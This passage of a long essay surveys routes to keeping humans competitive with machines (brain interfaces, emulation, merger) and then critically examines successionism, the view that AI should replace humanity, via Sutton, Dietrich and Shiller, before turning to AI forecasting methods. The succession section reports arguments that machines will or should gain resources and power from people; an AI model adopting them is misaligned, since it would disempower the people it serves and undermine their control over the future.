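In 2025, the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits a second from implants in sheep. However, the test measured how well software could tell which sounds the sheep were hearing, and brains take in information much faster than they act on it. The hardware improves slowly by the standards of computing. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis* (2011) that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

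### Brain emulation

Brain emulation would replace the biological brain with a computer model. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, divides the task into scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a model of how every neuron behaves, and running the model on a computer.

Scanning has advanced furthest. Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and trace the neurons from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Scientists published the first connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells. A human brain has about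 86 billion neurons. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain take up 1.4 million gigabytes, and the whole brain is more than a million times larger.

The number of neurons in the largest complete brain map doubled about every 4.3 years between the worm map and the fly map. At that rate, it would take nineteen more doublings, until about 2107, to map the human brain. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two maps, and automated tracing may speed up the work, but it indicates how much mapping remains.

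A connectome also leaves out much of what a working model needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience. Philip Shiu and colleagues showed in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) that the fly's wiring alone can predict which neurons make it feed when it tastes sugar. That is impressive for such a simple model, but it covers only a few reflexes. Forty years after the worm's map appeared, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

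The computing needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ operations a second for a model in which neurons simply fire or don't, and 10²² for one that includes their detailed electrical behaviour. Using the chips in the earlier example, emulating one person would take 2,500 chips and 3.5 megawatts with the simpler model, or 25 million chips with the detailed one. An instance of the language model needs a quarter of a chip. Early emulations would therefore be expensive workers, although cheaper chips and simpler models could change that.

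Neuroscientists do not expect emulation soon. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?* (2025), and the median estimate for the first human emulation was around 2125. Such surveys are weak evidence about distant technology, and the respondents may not have allowed for AI systems that do neuroscience. But if AI makes emulation possible, machines will already have overtaken people in at least neuroscience.

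| Route | State of the evidence | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic selection | Estimated gain of 2.5 to 11.5 IQ points a round | 25 years or more a round |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Partial restoration of speech and movement in a few dozen people | Recorded neurons double in about 7 years |
| Brain emulation | Complete map of a fly's brain | Median expert estimate of about 2125 for a human |
| AI models, for comparison | In commercial use | About 4 months a version |

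### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, rejects this comparison between people and machines because he thinks the two will merge. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that people would first add implants to their bodies and then live as software, and that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect it to remote computers, multiplying human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. People would then benefit from every improvement in machines.

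The usual objection to merging is that the biological part would slow down the whole. Amdahl's law, which limits how much AI can speed up research, also applies to a merged mind. If a tenth of its thinking still has to happen in the brain, the merged mind can be at most ten times faster than an unaided person. For it to be a million times faster, the brain could do only about half a minute of every year's worth of thinking, a limit that a machine without a brain would not face.

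Kurzweil largely accepts this arithmetic, since he expects the artificial part to eventually do almost all of the thinking. He would still call the result human, because he considers a person to be a pattern that can continue in another material. Merger in this sense keeps humans ahead of machines only if a mind that is 99.9999 per cent machine counts as human.

A better defence is that the brain could set the goals and leave the rest to the machine, just as a company's owner doesn't have to think as fast as the staff. But this works only if the machine does what the person wants, and the implant does little to ensure that. The person might also make the combination perform worse than the machine would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of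 the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was better at the task and to hurt when the AI was. None of the participants had implants, and a closer connection might help people judge when to defer to the machine, but it would not give them a reason to overrule it more often.

### Bostrom's disappearing minds

Emulation could remove the slow component, because an emulated person could run faster on faster chips and be copied like any other software. But this would also expose people to the same selection as machines. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what would survive this selection. He argued against the view that evolution can be trusted to keep producing good things because it produced intelligence and culture. Observers exist only on planets where evolution produced them, so they would see an encouraging record even if such success were extremely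 rare.

In Bostrom's first scenario, emulated minds hire specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for deciding how to run their lives. Those who insist on doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The result may be a rich and technically brilliant society of modules in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom has no objection to minds made of silicon, but he objects to this outcome because no one would be left to enjoy the wealth.

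In the second scenario, the minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Suppose a mind that spends a tenth of its time on music and friends earns a tenth less than one that always works, and so can pay for a tenth fewer copies. If the minds that always work start as 1 per cent of the population, they reach half after about 44 generations. That takes ten months at one generation a week, compared with 1,100 years at the human pace of about 25 years a generation.

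People today have leisure partly because they do not reproduce as fast as they could. They use contraception, and children take years to grow up, so the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom thinks this escape from natural selection is temporary and would end if minds could be copied freely.

He questions the hope that play might survive because it is useful as display, like a peacock's tail. Most display in nature attracts mates, which copied minds do not need. These minds could also prove their abilities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them. Some displays are worthless anyway. For example, chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

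The argument applies only if consciousness and play stop being an advantage, and Bostrom sees no strong reason to think that they will or that they won't. A conscious mind might be the most efficient way to combine many abilities, in which case selection would preserve it. Rest also helps humans work well, because tired people make mistakes. That reason for keeping rest is weaker for emulations, since an employer could replace a tired mind with a copy saved while it was fresh.

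### The proposed remedy

Bostrom rejects simply preventing such minds from arising. Exact copying stops random mutations, but minds also change as they learn and exchange modules, and some people alive now would happily give up leisure to have more copies. He would change the rewards instead. In the example above, a 10 per cent tax on the tireless minds would cancel their advantage, and spending the proceeds on the others would reverse it.

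He doubts that conscious minds could protect themselves simply by spending their own money. More productive rivals might rob them or take control of the government, and the conscious minds' own values might drift. Each might also leave others to pay for preserving their shared way of life.

A country that imposed the tax alone would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and selection would then act between countries. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a machine or a moral code that everyone enforced.

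This step is less secure than the rest. A slower-growing country disappears only if its rivals can take what it has. Bostrom allows that conscious minds might survive without falling in number while their share of the world shrinks. He calls this a disaster too, because of the resources in space that others would use. Readers who care mainly about the people who exist will find that outcome much less bad. A singleton would also have no competitor to replace it if it turned out badly. The surveillance that Bostrom thinks could help create one would be just as useful to a tyrant.

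Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, gives a more pessimistic version. He starts from a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman moved viral RNA from dish to dish, supplying everything it needed to copy itself. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, losing everything it didn't need for copying. Sotala argues that humans keep their nature only because constraints preserve it. People can't merge their minds, rewrite their desires or copy the best workers, and each technology that removes such a limit lets stripped-down rivals outcompete them. He expects a singleton to fail and humanity to vanish.

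The experiment illustrates selection well, but it is a poor model of an economy because Spiegelman's RNA could shed its other functions only while he did all the work of keeping it supplied. Minds that had to earn their hardware would need to keep whatever abilities customers paid for, although Bostrom worries that enjoyment may not be among them. A commenter on Sotala's essay called the argument strong, but objected that human development has so far run in the opposite direction to the one it predicts, that future minds might prefer what they had become, and that the essay describes the present human condition too favorably.

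### A new evolutionary individual

In Bostrom's scenario, modules combine into new kinds of agent because combining gives them an advantage. Biologists have studied similar mergers in the history of life. The mitochondria that supply energy to human cells, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Paul Rainey (2023), of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people and AI could combine in the same way. His proposal is more specific than Kurzweil's merger. A person and an AI would become one evolutionary individual if Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection held for such pairs, and not just for people.

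An outside rule can make the two partners depend on each other for survival, even if they are not physically joined. Rainey describes an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in glowing red or green. They grew together in 60 small wells, and every two days the experimenters used 30 of these communities to start 60 new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over everywhere after 35 rounds, but both strains survived when they chose the 30 closest to an equal mixture.

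For humans, the rule would give every child a copy of a parent's AI, including what it has learned from living with that parent, so the child would inherit genes and software together. Rainey suggests that inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria, because it avoids conflict between two versions. Families already pass on phones and accounts haphazardly, and he thinks a law could easily make such inheritance compulsory. He also worries that governments or religious groups might tamper with what children inherit.

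He rejects the objection that AI is just another tool, like a hammer, because a hammer does not learn from its owner and respond. AI's ability to do this makes it easier for people and AI to become dependent on each other, but it doesn't make them reproduce together.

The pace of AI development is a further difficulty, because selection on such pairs would take place over human generations, and software inherited from a parent would be dozens of versions out of date. If the child switched to the newest model, as most people would, the inheritance would be lost. A personal memory file might survive the switch, but families would then differ only in that file, and selection could act on it only if it affected how many children they had.

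By 2026 Rainey had become more cautious. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he distinguishes AI that influences human evolution without reproducing, AI that reproduces and forms partnerships with people, and AI that children inherit. He places today's language models in the first category, where no human-AI pair reproduces as a unit. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that Rainey's paper does not predict a transition in individuality. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt considers it unclear how people and reproducing AI lineages could undergo one.

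In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Edward Ruoyang Shi (2026) applies a test of thinking rather than reproduction. Shi describes five levels, from a tool that people can put down without changing how they think to a system in which person and machine jointly maintain and revise memories of events. A navigation app stays outside the mind even if its user depends on it. Shi finds that some uses of AI already go beyond the tool level, while the highest level is "not established". Failing Shi's test does not rule out Rainey's proposal, since a beehive can evolve as a unit without having a single mind. But today's pairs of people and AI also fail Rainey's test, so for now AI remains something people use rather than part of a new individual.

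Companies might make this transition before families do. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that if a firm's routines and knowledge were stored in AI, someone could copy them to a new site and recruit new staff, producing an offspring firm that resembled its parent. Selection could then act much faster on firms than on families, and would favour employees who complied with the system. Rainey warns that creating AI would not entitle humans to control the combination. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes and now work under the control of the cell's nucleus, and people could likewise become essential but subordinate.

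## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

Some people who expect machines to replace humans would welcome it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this view successionism, and its defenders include a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

### Forecast and judgement

Whether succession is likely is a separate question from whether it would be good, but writers who favour it often treat the forecast as a reason to welcome it. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, does this in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*. He suggests that the universe was always going to produce AI as its next major stage, "in which case it should be embraced". He gives no reason why something inevitable should be embraced, and most people try to delay death even though it is inevitable too.

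Sutton supports the forecast in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. The last step is the weakest, since the most intelligent people seldom run governments. Even if all four steps are right, the outcome could still be terrible, and Patel accepts them but remains worried. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, lists six speakers who expect AI to become humanity's successor species and classes their argument as pessimistic.

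Successionists also make two judgements that the critical essay *Alignment and succession* separates. Control successionism holds that humans should not steer the future. Experiential successionism holds that a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be better than one with humans in it. Someone who wanted wise machines to govern a thriving human population would accept the first but could reject the second.

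### Proud parents

Moravec's comparison of robots with children assumes that machines share whatever makes it right for parents to give way to their children. Children succeed parents who would have died anyway, but machines might also replace the children people would otherwise have had. Sutton thinks people can choose to see AIs as offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replies that kinship wouldn't settle the matter, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a new generation of them.

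Sutton is proud because the universe is passing from replication to design. People can have children without understanding how a child's mind works, but designers understand what they make and can change it. He ranks this transition with the formation of stars and planets and the origin of life. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change.

The contested premise is that such a large transition is good. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs also caused a large transition. Today's AI also fits his description poorly, because developers train models without fully understanding how they work. On openness to change, Patel observes that a Russian unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of revolution was being proposed.

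### Dietrich's argument from human wrongdoing

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), bases his case on how badly people behave:

1. Humans do enormous harm to other species and to one another.
2. Much of this harm comes from evolved tendencies that education can't remove.
3. People could build machines that have the good parts of human nature without these tendencies.
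4. People should therefore build the machines and then let themselves die out.

For the first premise, he cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species will be extinct in a century if people go on destroying the biosphere at the current rate. For the second, he relies on evolutionary explanations of rape and child abuse, which other researchers dispute. Even if they are right, an evolved tendency can respond to circumstances. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that homicide rates in western Europe fell more than tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change to be a likely cause.

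The third premise is also doubtful. Machines would begin without an evolutionary past, but they would acquire one if they competed and copied themselves, and selection might then favour similar vices. The political scientist Charles Rubin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003) that Kurzweil expects a machine world to use about half its computing power for security, which suggests that it would not be peaceful.

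The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. If the machines were good enough to run a peaceful planet, they might also be able to stop people from doing most of the harm, and people could then stay.

### Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), offers the most careful argument. It doesn't require people to be wicked, only that other beings could have better lives:

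1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait of natural ones, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing and cruelty, so artificial lives could be much better than human ones.
3. Artificial beings would also use land, energy and materials more efficiently.
4. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are.
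5. It would therefore be good for humanity to die out and leave its resources to artificial successors.

Shiller calls the fourth premise the Future Beneficence Principle and derives it from the common view that it is wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain today. A different climate policy would change which couples met and when they had children, so the victims of a bad policy would not have existed under a good one. If the bad policy is still wrong, it must be because it is wrong to choose a worse future over a better one. Shiller sees no clear line between making that choice and declining to create a better future.

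A critic can accept all of this and still deny that extinction would do people little harm. Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation being smaller than the last, with the final humans enjoying the company of their artificial offspring. He also allows that people may have a right to go on having children, which makes the conclusion much less drastic. If 99 per cent of eight billion people chose artificial successors and the rest raised enough children to replace themselves, 80 million humans would remain indefinitely. Shiller would also accept keeping a token number of humans in small communities, in reply to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. His dispute with the remaining humans would be over how much land and energy they could keep.

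Another objection is that people could improve themselves instead of being replaced. Shiller answers that designing good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for it, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. The earlier comparison of solar panels with wheat suggests that machines do use land more efficiently than people. But this favours machines only if they have lives that can go well or badly.

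### Successors that feel nothing

George Eliot worried in 1879 about a planet full of machinery with no one to experience it, and Bostrom later gave reasons why selection might produce such a planet. If the machines that replaced humans had no experiences, their world might contain science and art but nobody to enjoy either.

Some people think a world without consciousness could still have value. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) suggests that unconscious successors could preserve human knowledge and skills. If knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good in themselves, a machine could have these goods without feeling anything. Some philosophers think a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs and plans continue in the right way. On that view, people might survive human extinction as unconscious software.

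*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the paper, tests this idea with a choice. Suppose you could have many extra years of life, but you would spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, while becoming a superb pianist or finishing a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. The commentary's author expects few people to want those years. The same doubt applies to a world where programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go champion, surpassed past achievements in every field with no conscious observer.

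The objection is strong, but Dietrich and Shiller both assume that the successors will be conscious, so it doesn't refute their arguments but does limit when anyone could act on them.

Whether machines can be conscious remains open. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism and that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories. Such sceptics sometimes point out that AI systems do not build and maintain themselves as cells do. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that engineers could design ordinary AI systems to do so, and he doubts that consciousness requires it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 254 researchers in the field split about two to one over whether AI that can suffer could ever exist.

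### What existing people would lose

Even if the machines that replaced humans were conscious and happy, their well-being would not compensate people whose land or income they had taken. A landlord who evicts one family to house a happier one similarly wrongs the first. The objection applies to most of the routes to succession described earlier, in which people lose wages, property or power without agreeing to it. Shiller's voluntary version mostly avoids this objection.

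Replacement might still be a loss even then. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that humans become infertile. Everyone alive has a full life, but nobody comes after them. He expects many people would lose interest in what they were doing, because much of it matters to them only if others will carry it on. Shiller would answer that the artificial progeny could carry it on. That may be true of mathematics, but machines would have little use for a cure for human cancer.

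### Attachment and history

Other philosophers deny that a better replacement makes up for the loss of something valuable. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen argues that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could exchange it for something more valuable. A parent would not swap a child for a more gifted one. Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without people. He thinks a human who sided with them would have misunderstood what ethics is for, since people have no neutral standpoint from which to judge their own existence.

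Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. The comparison is hasty, because people also favour their own children and few call that prejudice. But partiality has limits, and it may justify keeping humanity alive without justifying cruelty to conscious machines.

*Alignment and succession* uses the example of a forest to argue for attachment to what already exists. If someone offered to replace the forest with plastic plants that had more of every quality its visitors can name, the visitors would refuse, even though they couldn't list everything they value in the original. One commenter replies that plastic is a poor replacement, and that a forest with taller trees, more species and no ticks might well be better. The commenter adds that loggers have already replaced most of America's old forests with worse ones. Still, the commenter would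 not want the improved forest everywhere, because variety has value too.

The essay concludes that people may defend their place in the world without proving that they deserve it. The same commenter objects that machines and the companies that build them could claim the same right to pursue their own goals. If everyone has that right, the strongest will win, and they may be machines. The essay's principle therefore gives powerful machines no reason to hold back, even though it gives people a reason to resist.

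*Eigenism* (2026) ties moral weight to well-being that is connected to other lives, and to what an individual brings to a community that nobody else could. A billion interchangeable agents would then add relatively little value, so the theory rules out mass replacement by copies. But it also seems to have the unwelcome implication that a lonely person's suffering would count for less than a popular person's.

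Rubin gives the humanist version of the objection, arguing that courage, love and charity are inseparable from being mortal and having a body, so a life without limits would lack them. But Shiller argues that designers could give artificial beings whatever limits make a life better, including death. He adds that evolution is unlikely to have given people exactly the right amount of misery.

Rubin's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that people can judge a post-human world only by human standards, which its inhabitants may not share. The future that Moravec and Kurzweil describe, full of fast thought and bodiless travel, seems to him like one that people like them would enjoy. He contrasts it with a Jewish story in which a pious carter dies and God grants his wish to go on being a carter.

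### Who could decide

Rubin also asks who "we" are when enthusiasts say what we will become, and whether they have a Chinese peasant in mind. A few companies could build successors that changed everyone's life, though nobody has given them the authority to. Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, and he thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the future should go. But building a successor species also imposes a future on people who don't want one. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he favours decentralised cooperation in which people or machines pursue different goals to mutual benefit. Such coexistence protects people only while machines gain something from them.

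Surveys suggest that most people would not consent to extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about extinction within the next century. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent called it bad and 6 to 10 per cent called it good. In an earlier study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 78 per cent of 183 Americans called extinction bad when the only other answer was "not bad".

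These figures are weaker evidence about succession. Most participants in the 2026 surveys pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, although on average they considered extinction bad even without the suffering. One of their main reasons was the loss of all human progress, which machines might preserve. Another was the duty to protect future generations, and people who accept Moravec's comparison would count machines as future generations.

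Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked for forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked how good or bad the long-run impact would be for humanity, but gave human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" result, so a researcher who welcomed succession by machines had no clear way to record that view.

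### Worthy successors

Some writers take a middle position and would accept only good successors. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so far beyond people that they would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium he organised on the idea in New York in September 2025. Lavazza and Vilaça are more cautious. They hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and would create successors only as a fallback, in case a pandemic or climate change threatened to end humanity.

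| Source | What the successors must be like | Why this is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Able to live much better lives than humans | Nobody can measure well-being across such different minds |
| Dietrich | Conscious and morally better than humans | Good behaviour under human control may not last without it |
| Lavazza and Vilaça | At least sentient or rational, with the best human qualities | People disagree about which qualities are best |
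| *AI Successors Worth Creating?* | Conscious, with humanity's better qualities | No test of machine consciousness has general acceptance |

Lavazza and Vilaça would let an algorithm help choose the qualities, since people might not agree in time. But someone would have to decide what the algorithm should aim for, and people might disagree about that too. Faggella's standard is a quality he calls "potentia". *Alignment and succession* objects that single standards of this kind give absurd results when maximised. For example, random noise has the greatest complexity on one common mathematical definition.

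Consciousness is especially hard to test in language models, because they learn from text in which people describe their feelings. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed asking a machine about ideas such as life after death, which a being without experiences might struggle to grasp. The test works only if the machine has not learned such ideas from people, and today's models were trained on millions of pages about them.

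Uncertainty about whether machine successors would be conscious favours waiting. A commenter on *The memetics of AI successionism* puts the position as "Let future people choose AI, not us". Suppose a human future has a value of 1, and successors would be worth 3 if conscious and nothing if not, with even chances. Replacing people now has an expected value of 1.5, while finding out first and giving way only if the successors are conscious has an expected value of 2. If the future lasts a million years, waiting a century would lose little of its value.

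Waiting could do harm if machines were already conscious and people treated them badly, as another commenter on *Alignment and succession* fears. Treating them better would address that without handing them the world, and the public might support it. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 68 per cent of respondents agreed that if a language model developed the capacity to suffer, people must not cause it unnecessary suffering. The more serious difficulty is that waiting helps only if someone devises a reliable test and people still control the decision when they get the result.

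## How to tell a trend from a speculation

Waiting for a reliable test of machine consciousness makes sense only if there is time to wait, and informed forecasters disagree by decades about how much time there is. Some extend measured trends. Others reason from physical law, formal models, past cases or expert opinion. These methods support different kinds of claim, and forecasters often go wrong when they use a method for a claim it can't support, such as predicting a date from a calculation that shows only what is possible.

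### What physical law can establish

Drexler called his method exploratory engineering. The engineer uses well-understood physics to design something nobody can yet build, and leaves wide safety margins because no one can test the result. If the calculations are right, future technology will be able to do at least as well as the design. The calculations don't show who will build it, when, or by what intermediate steps.

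Space travel is the best precedent. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the calculation that a rocket could leave the Earth. A rocket with exhaust speed *v*, starting mass *m*₀ and final mass *m*₁ gains a speed of

*v* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket has to start at roughly 8.5 times its final mass. That is difficult but possible. Readers of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation in 1903 could have concluded that spaceflight was possible, but they could not have used it to predict that the first satellite would fly in 1957.

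Physical law is more decisive when it rules something out. Energy use on Earth can't double every year for 13 years, whatever anyone invents. A finding that a design is possible is less certain because the designer may have overlooked an effect, as Smalley alleged of Drexler's assemblers, or assumed components that nobody knows how to make, as the designers of NASA's lunar factory did.

### Models, precedents and experts

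A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, which is why Cowen asked for one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a range for each of its inputs. The range for how fast AI systems get more efficient at a fixed task is about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Another input comes from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, so any flaw in those measurements carries over into the model. Researchers can use such a model to find out which quantity they most need to measure, but they still have to measure it.

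Past cases are useful only if they resemble the new one, and people disagree about which ones do. Economists who expect AI to create jobs cite earlier waves of automation, while those who expect it to destroy them cite horses. A forecaster who trusts no comparison can still use the record of failure itself. If people have tried to do something for *n* years without success, and nothing else is known, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of success within the next *m* years at

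*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers have been trying to build machines with human-level intelligence since about 1956. After 70 years, the rule gives a 12 per cent chance of success in the next ten. It doesn't account for anything researchers have learned since then, so it is a starting point for people who don't know what to make of that evidence.

Surveys record what experts believe, but it is hard to tell how much the experts know. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported that experts' predictions about AI looked just like those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes a reason to ignore the experts, but it doesn't show that they forecast well.

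Researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers about when machines would outperform people. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do so at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation could be automated only by 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so people who had thought this through would probably not have given dates 69 years apart.

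### Moravec's dated forecasts

Extrapolation is easier to check than the other methods because it produces dates. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec predicted four generations of general-purpose robots and gave their computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

| Dates | Computing power | Predicted ability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Moving around buildings and handling everyday objects | Computing on time; general-purpose robots still rare |
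| 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Learning on the job, with robotics perhaps the world's largest industry | Learning demonstrated; industry far smaller |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Simulating the world and imitating people | Both demonstrated, neither in common use |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 MIPS | Reasoning and understanding language | Software does both, mostly without a body |

The last figure is probably a slip, since it is below the 10,000,000 MIPS that Moravec thought a brain needed. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) kept the dates but raised the figure to 30,000,000.

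Hans Moravec's hardware forecasts were good and, if anything, cautious. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he reported in December 2000 that research robots had reached 1,000 MIPS, at the start of the first period in his forecast. In the mid-1980s he had expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10 trillion operations a second by 2020 or 2030, and a $700 graphics card passed that speed in 2017. In 2022 Nvidia released a computer for robots that performs up to 275 trillion simple operations a second, about nine times his figure for the human-level generation. The comparison is loose because these operations are low-precision, but by his measure, a lack of computing power can't be what prevents robots from doing housework.

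Moravec's forecasts of what robots would do were much worse. He expected the first generation to spread from factories and offices into homes, perhaps with a housecleaning program. More than fifteen years after the period he gave for that generation ended, manufacturers still make only about 17,000 humanoids a year. Reasoning and language, which he assigned to the last generation, arrived first. He had pointed out that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, but he still expected robots to master movement before they could hold a conversation.

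His forecasts therefore failed when he inferred ability from computing power, for which he had no measured trend. He compared robots with animals instead, and his comparisons changed. In 1993 he classed a robot with 1,000 MIPS as a reptile, but in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) he called the same computing power about right for a guppy.

The 2004 note also records how his estimate of the brain changed:

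| When he made the estimate | Brain's operations a second | When computers would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec's estimate of how much computation the brain does rose a hundredfold. Because he expected computers to improve a thousandfold every twenty years, an error of that size would delay his forecast by only about 13 years. A forecast based on exponential growth can still be useful despite a large error about the target, as long as the growth continues, but not if it measures the wrong quantity. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected robots to begin rivalling human intelligence by 2050 and admitted that robotics had failed to live up to earlier predictions.

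### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil made enough dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for others to grade. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group graded them separately and more harshly. In 2020, a group of 34 volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

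| Predictions and assessors | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| For 2009, Kurzweil himself | 94% | 6% |
| For 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| For 2009, second group | 30% | 57% |
| For 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers could not decide about the rest. Kurzweil's ratings differ from his assessors' partly because he marked 108 predictions, while Armstrong found 172 statements, and because he interpreted his own vague sentences generously.

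We can also learn little about a forecaster's skill from a percentage unless we know how hard the predictions were. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys but that most local roads would still be conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50 per cent even though the correct half predicted no change. But some of his successes were far from obvious in 1999, such as his prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded almost everything they did.

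Kurzweil's errors had a pattern. The assessors unanimously rejected five of his predictions for 2019, all about realistic virtual presence or touch. A commenter on Armstrong's assessment thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had been more accurate about software, such as speech recognition and translation. He predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer would match the brain, which he put at about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but computers at that price were still many times slower. His admirers suggest that he is usually right but ten years early, or that events take twice as long as he expects. Marking the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039 would test both ideas.

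### METR's time horizon

Moravec had no measure of what machines could do, so he relied on how fast they computed. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure ability itself. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the average time of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, normally six times each, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

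ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. The model's ability sets *α*, and *β* is how steeply the chance of success falls each time tasks double in length. The 50 per cent horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>, the task length at which *p* is one half.

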